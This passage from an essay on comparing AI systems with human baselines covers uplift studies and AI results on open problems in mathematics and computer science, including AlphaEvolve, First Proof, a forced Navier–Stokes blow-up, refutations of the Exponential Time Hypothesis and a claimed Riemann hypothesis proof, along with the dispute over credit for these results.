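One way around this is to keep using old estimates. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes sizing tasks by how long an unaided person would have needed in 2022, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, and then timing people who use the latest AI. But the result depends on the estimate, which is now hard to check.

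METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares people using two different AI models, with no unaided group. METR randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Because METR fixed the task, participants could not withhold the tasks that AI would have helped with most.

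Like TasteVal's compute multiplier, this speed-up is the time one side needs for a given result divided by the time the other side needs. But the pilot counts hours of human work, not hours on a chip, and both sides are people working with an AI model, so the speed-up measures how much better one model is than another as a tool. A speed-up of 1.8 is compatible with Fable 5 being worse than an unaided expert, or with Fable 5 doing nearly all the work.

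"The same tools" can therefore mean at least two different comparisons. If experts may use everything except AI, the result shows whether the model is better than a person, provided people still work well without AI. If experts may also use the model they are competing against, the result shows whether a person adds anything to it. A sensible expert should rarely do much worse than the model alone in this second comparison, since the expert can always accept its suggestions. A tie would mean the expert no longer added anything, which is a much harder standard for the AI to meet than beating an unaided expert.

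According to *cyborg evals*, chess programs had overtaken the best humans by 2005, but for about two more years a person working with a program could beat a program alone. That advantage was in dispute from 2010 and gone by 2017. Opus 5.5 has overtaken human experts on TasteVal's eight tasks, at least when compared with the best of about three. Jaffe and Sherburn could let the same experts consult Opus 5.5 and test whether they then beat the model working alone.

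## Open problems in mathematics and computer science

The human baseline for an open problem is the record of everyone who has worked on it, so researchers don't have to recruit people for the comparison. TasteVal's experts had 40 hours of chip time for each attempt, while people have had decades to work on a famous open problem. InnovationEval based its threshold on a human success, but no one has solved an open problem, so a single correct solution is enough to surpass the human baseline.

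Every demonstrator and every living expert scores zero on an open problem, and so does a composite of the best human answers. A model that solves the problem therefore beats all three baselines, which is why unsolved problems in mathematics have become popular tests.

The human baseline for an open problem is zero solutions, but that doesn't show how hard anyone tried to solve it. *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. If one mathematician had spent a week on a problem every two years for 80 years, it would have received 40 weeks of work, less than ten specialists could do in a month and a half. A problem's age is therefore a poor guide to what experts would achieve if they had the AI's resources and a reason to concentrate on it.

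Developers can also try many problems and announce only the ones they solve. This weakens the inference that a model is better at mathematics in general, but not the claim that it beat everyone on a particular problem.

### Forty-eight multiplications instead of 49

Some records are broken by a small margin. The standard way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are 2-by-2 matrices, and using his method at both levels, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1.

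In AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then rewrite the best versions. In this case, the program being rewritten searched for ways to multiply matrices.

Nobody recorded how long people spent trying to beat 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. That figure took almost no work beyond Strassen's original discovery, since it comes from applying his method twice. Many researchers were more interested in how fast the number of operations grows for enormous matrices. With *n* rows, Strassen's method needs roughly *n*^2.807 operations and AlphaEvolve's roughly *n*^2.792. People had already brought the exponent below 2.372, but with methods that are faster only for matrices too large to be practical.

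Other methods had gone below 49 under different rules. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed only 47 multiplications in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A method Abraham Waksman published in 1970 needs 46, but it relies on *a* × *b* equaling *b* × *a*. This is true of complex numbers but not of matrices, so the method can't be used on blocks within a larger matrix as Strassen's can.

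AlphaEvolve set a record among methods that work on matrix blocks. For multiplying only two 4-by-4 complex matrices, the human record was already better and was 55 years old.

AlphaEvolve's developers also reported its results on more than 50 other open problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. These rates matter because reporting only selected successes could overstate how often the system surpasses the best known result.

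### First Proof: problems that people had just solved

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on ten questions that mathematicians had already answered in their research but had not yet published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The systems had 24 hours for the whole set, with no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them, and an answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

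OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of the ten problems at a total cost of $117. The other three systems were harnesses, programs that call a public model many times and check or combine its answers. One led by ETH Zurich solved six for $3,186, one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) solved five for $4,799, and one from Princeton solved one after technical faults disrupted its run. Together the systems solved seven. The Zurich system produced no answer to Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it would probably have solved that problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* therefore reports the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten.

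Nature reported that the systems did not match the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. That is true if the human score is ten out of ten, but that score was guaranteed because the organisers only accepted problems that somebody had solved. The answer key to the medical cases had the same advantage. The choice of problems also put AI at a disadvantage. In preliminary tests, each with a 30-minute limit, several leading models solved none of the ten, and the organisers dropped two other candidate problems whose answers followed easily from published results.

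The systems fell short of the combined results of specialists who each chose their own problem and worked on it for as long as it took. No single mathematician attempted the whole set, which covered ten fields, including computability theory and von Neumann algebras, and it is doubtful that any one person could have solved six of the problems in a day.

The contributors also described how hard their problems were. The table compares their accounts with the number of systems that passed.

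| Problem | Human time, by the contributors' account | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | 2 weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
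| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months for two people | 2 of 3 |

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the AI systems could solve it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the lattice problem, which two mathematicians had worked on for months, for $11. Every system failed on the metric geometry problem, which had taken Larry Guth of MIT the equivalent of three or four full working days. On that problem, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem.

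The human times are not strictly comparable with the systems' times. The two mathematicians behind the lattice problem spent part of their months of work on a larger conjecture before they realised what they could prove. The systems received the finished statement and an instruction to prove it, which implied that it was true.

Much of the systems' success came from adapting human work. Richard Schwartz had solved a conjecture after about four years of intermittent effort, and he set a variant of it. Three systems solved the variant by translating his published proof, in places line by line, and none properly credited him. By contrast, the Zurich system's answer to Problem 5 took a different route from the three human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

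Husain notes that Google's mathematical system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos did not take part. First Proof admitted only publicly available models, so its results apply to the models mathematicians could buy in May 2026. Laboratories already had stronger systems.

### The forced Navier–Stokes proof

Three months later, OpenAI solved a problem that no human had solved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity *u* of a fluid changes with time *t*:

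∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity, which smooths out differences in speed, and *f* is any external force. The condition on the right means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for determining whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

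On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force. One can always choose a motion that blows up and then solve the equation for the force that produces it, but usually that force also becomes infinite and causes the breakdown. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin thread. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all grow enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. A computer check in the proof language Lean confirmed the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI model had yet produced.

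OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also reports that its staff assigned the four official versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents. Two versions ask for a proof of smoothness, and two ask for a blow-up with a force allowed. The staff also set the agents some easier problems, and about 100 agents solved one of these in roughly 50 hours by showing that a fluid without viscosity can blow up even when no force acts on it. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

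On this account, people chose the problems and managed the search, but the agents supplied the mathematics in the follow-up prompts. The agents still received more human help than the First Proof systems did.

### The dispute over credit

Whether the agents' method came from people is disputed. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to produce blow-ups with an outside force. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach about a year before the announcement. Buckmaster worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and used language models to explore the possibilities. On 15 August they proved a blow-up under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the equations without viscosity.

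Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its effort after information about this unpublished work had reached the company. Hardly anyone else was trying to approach the prize problem through a smooth force, and Buckmaster doubts that a model given only the problem statement would find that approach within days. Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into Codex and says that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had trained the model on them, but does not claim to know that it had.

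OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says the rumour was that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair released it. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly, and that its agents' result for the Euler equations needs no force, while the pair's does. It recognises the pair's priority on the forced version.

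Even if the rumour contained no mathematics, it helped OpenAI by suggesting that such problems were now within reach. OpenAI was trying all four versions, so it need not have learned of the forced route from the rumour. But the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The method could therefore draw heavily on human work even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the more practical question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

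For the ceiling claim, the dispute affects what the proof shows about where new ideas come from, but not the comparison of results, since no person had proved the forced Navier–Stokes blow-up before OpenAI's system did.

OpenAI's result was the strongest for only about ten weeks. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger one on 20 November. Their result shows that the fluid can blow up with no outside force, and AI again did much of the work.

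### How much work 10,000 agents did

A group of about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Multiplying the two gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours.

The figure of 880,000 agent-hours is probably an overestimate, because OpenAI moved many agents onto the problem partway through. But it doesn't seem wildly wrong, because the agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. That works out to about 41 tokens a second, a plausible speed for an agent that writes without stopping. If the true number of agent-hours were ten times smaller, each agent would have had to write over 400 tokens a second.

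An agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work, and other ways of converting the run into human time give very different answers. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 130 billion tokens make nearly 100 billion words, which would take about 5,400 working years to speak aloud at 150 words a minute. Axios reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If the run cost $3 million, the same money would buy about 25,000 hours of an expert's time, or 13 working years, at the $119 an hour that TasteVal paid.

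| What is counted | Calculation | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10,000 agents × 88 hours | 440 |
| Words | 130 billion tokens, spoken aloud | About 5,400 |
| Money | $3 million (assumed) at $119 an hour | About 13 |

An agent-hour is worth more than a human hour in some ways, because an agent can read a long paper in seconds and never gets tired. But ten thousand copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes, so many may repeat each other's work. OpenAI tried to prevent this by encouraging different groups to take different approaches. An agent also can't leave a problem and return a month later with a new idea, as mathematicians often do.

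The human effort on the problem is even harder to measure. If 50 mathematicians had each given it a quarter of their time for the roughly 90 years since Jean Leray's work in 1934, they would have spent about 1,100 working years. But that total would include the time spent inventing the theory that the agents could look up. The agents' 440 years cover only the last step, so comparing the two figures doesn't establish that the agents were more efficient.

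The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages in under four days. No human group has worked on the problem that way. Nobody knows whether 10,000 experts working together for ten years, a total of 100,000 working years, would have solved it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The next major result overturned an assumption held by many computer scientists. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether any choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "A or B or not C". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, but people had found algorithms that take about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2 to the power 0.386*n*.

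According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this exponent can't shrink indefinitely, because there is some fixed fraction *δ* greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*δn*) steps on the hardest cases. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-found algorithm that disproves the hypothesis. Each algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any fraction *δ*, however small, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(*δn*) steps once *n* is large enough. Genewein and colleagues list both refutations among the results that may one day cost a few dollars to reproduce.

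People contributed less to Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm than to the Navier–Stokes proof. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

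Those simpler proofs suggest that the solution was not far beyond human understanding. Researchers may have missed it partly because they were not looking. Many assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, and someone who believes an algorithm can't exist has little reason to spend years searching for one. The human record on this question therefore reflects expectations as well as ability.

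### The Riemann hypothesis

Many mathematicians considered the Riemann hypothesis the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It implies that the standard formula for the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in that language. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

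The proof also partly addresses the worry about selection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the problems AI solved earlier might have been famous ones that happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the test of a dangerously capable system, and a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

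Mowshowitz quotes at length Alpöge's statement describing what each side contributed. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that appeared in a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right analogous setting for the full problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me". For example, the method needs a quantity that is hard to find among whole numbers. The plan was to imitate it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem decades earlier. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result by OpenAI on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November, just under six weeks later.

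Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. There is some evidence for this. Claude attempted the hypothesis in August at Anthropic's request and produced a new result about the zeta function, the function at the centre of the problem, but no proof. OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem in September and did not solve the Riemann Hypothesis either.

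Neither attempt settles the matter. OpenAI moved agents from its other problems to Navier–Stokes, so its attempt on the Riemann hypothesis may have lasted only two or three days. The models were also improving quickly, and the result of 6 October did not exist in August or September. The proof shows that one expert working with Claude went beyond what mathematicians had achieved in over 150 years. Anthropic could have tested how much of this depended on Alpöge by giving the same model the October result and letting it work alone for the same six weeks.

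### What kind of ceiling these proofs break

If the ceiling claim means that a system trained on human data can never do what no human has done, these proofs refute it. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are the clearest evidence, because Anthropic's model found the main idea unaided and nobody disputes whose method it was. The other two proofs also went beyond what humans had done, but with more help from people.

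The proofs do not show whether imitation alone could have produced these results. OpenAI says little about how it trained its internal model, but reinforcement learning accounts for much of the progress of its earlier reasoning models, and Anthropic's models use it too. The Navier–Stokes run also used an enormous search. Testing imitation would require a model trained only to predict text and given one attempt at each problem, with no program to check its work.

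The proofs also do not test Silver and Sutton's ceiling on learning from experts' opinions, because Lean accepts a correct proof regardless of what mathematicians think of it.

There is also no comparison with experts who had equal resources. The work of Buckmaster and Alpöge comes closest. The two of them started from published human ideas and had far less computing than OpenAI. They reached the forced Euler result before OpenAI announced anything, and the stronger Navier–Stokes result ten weeks after it. But they relied heavily on language models throughout, so their success can't show how far two mathematicians would have got without such models.
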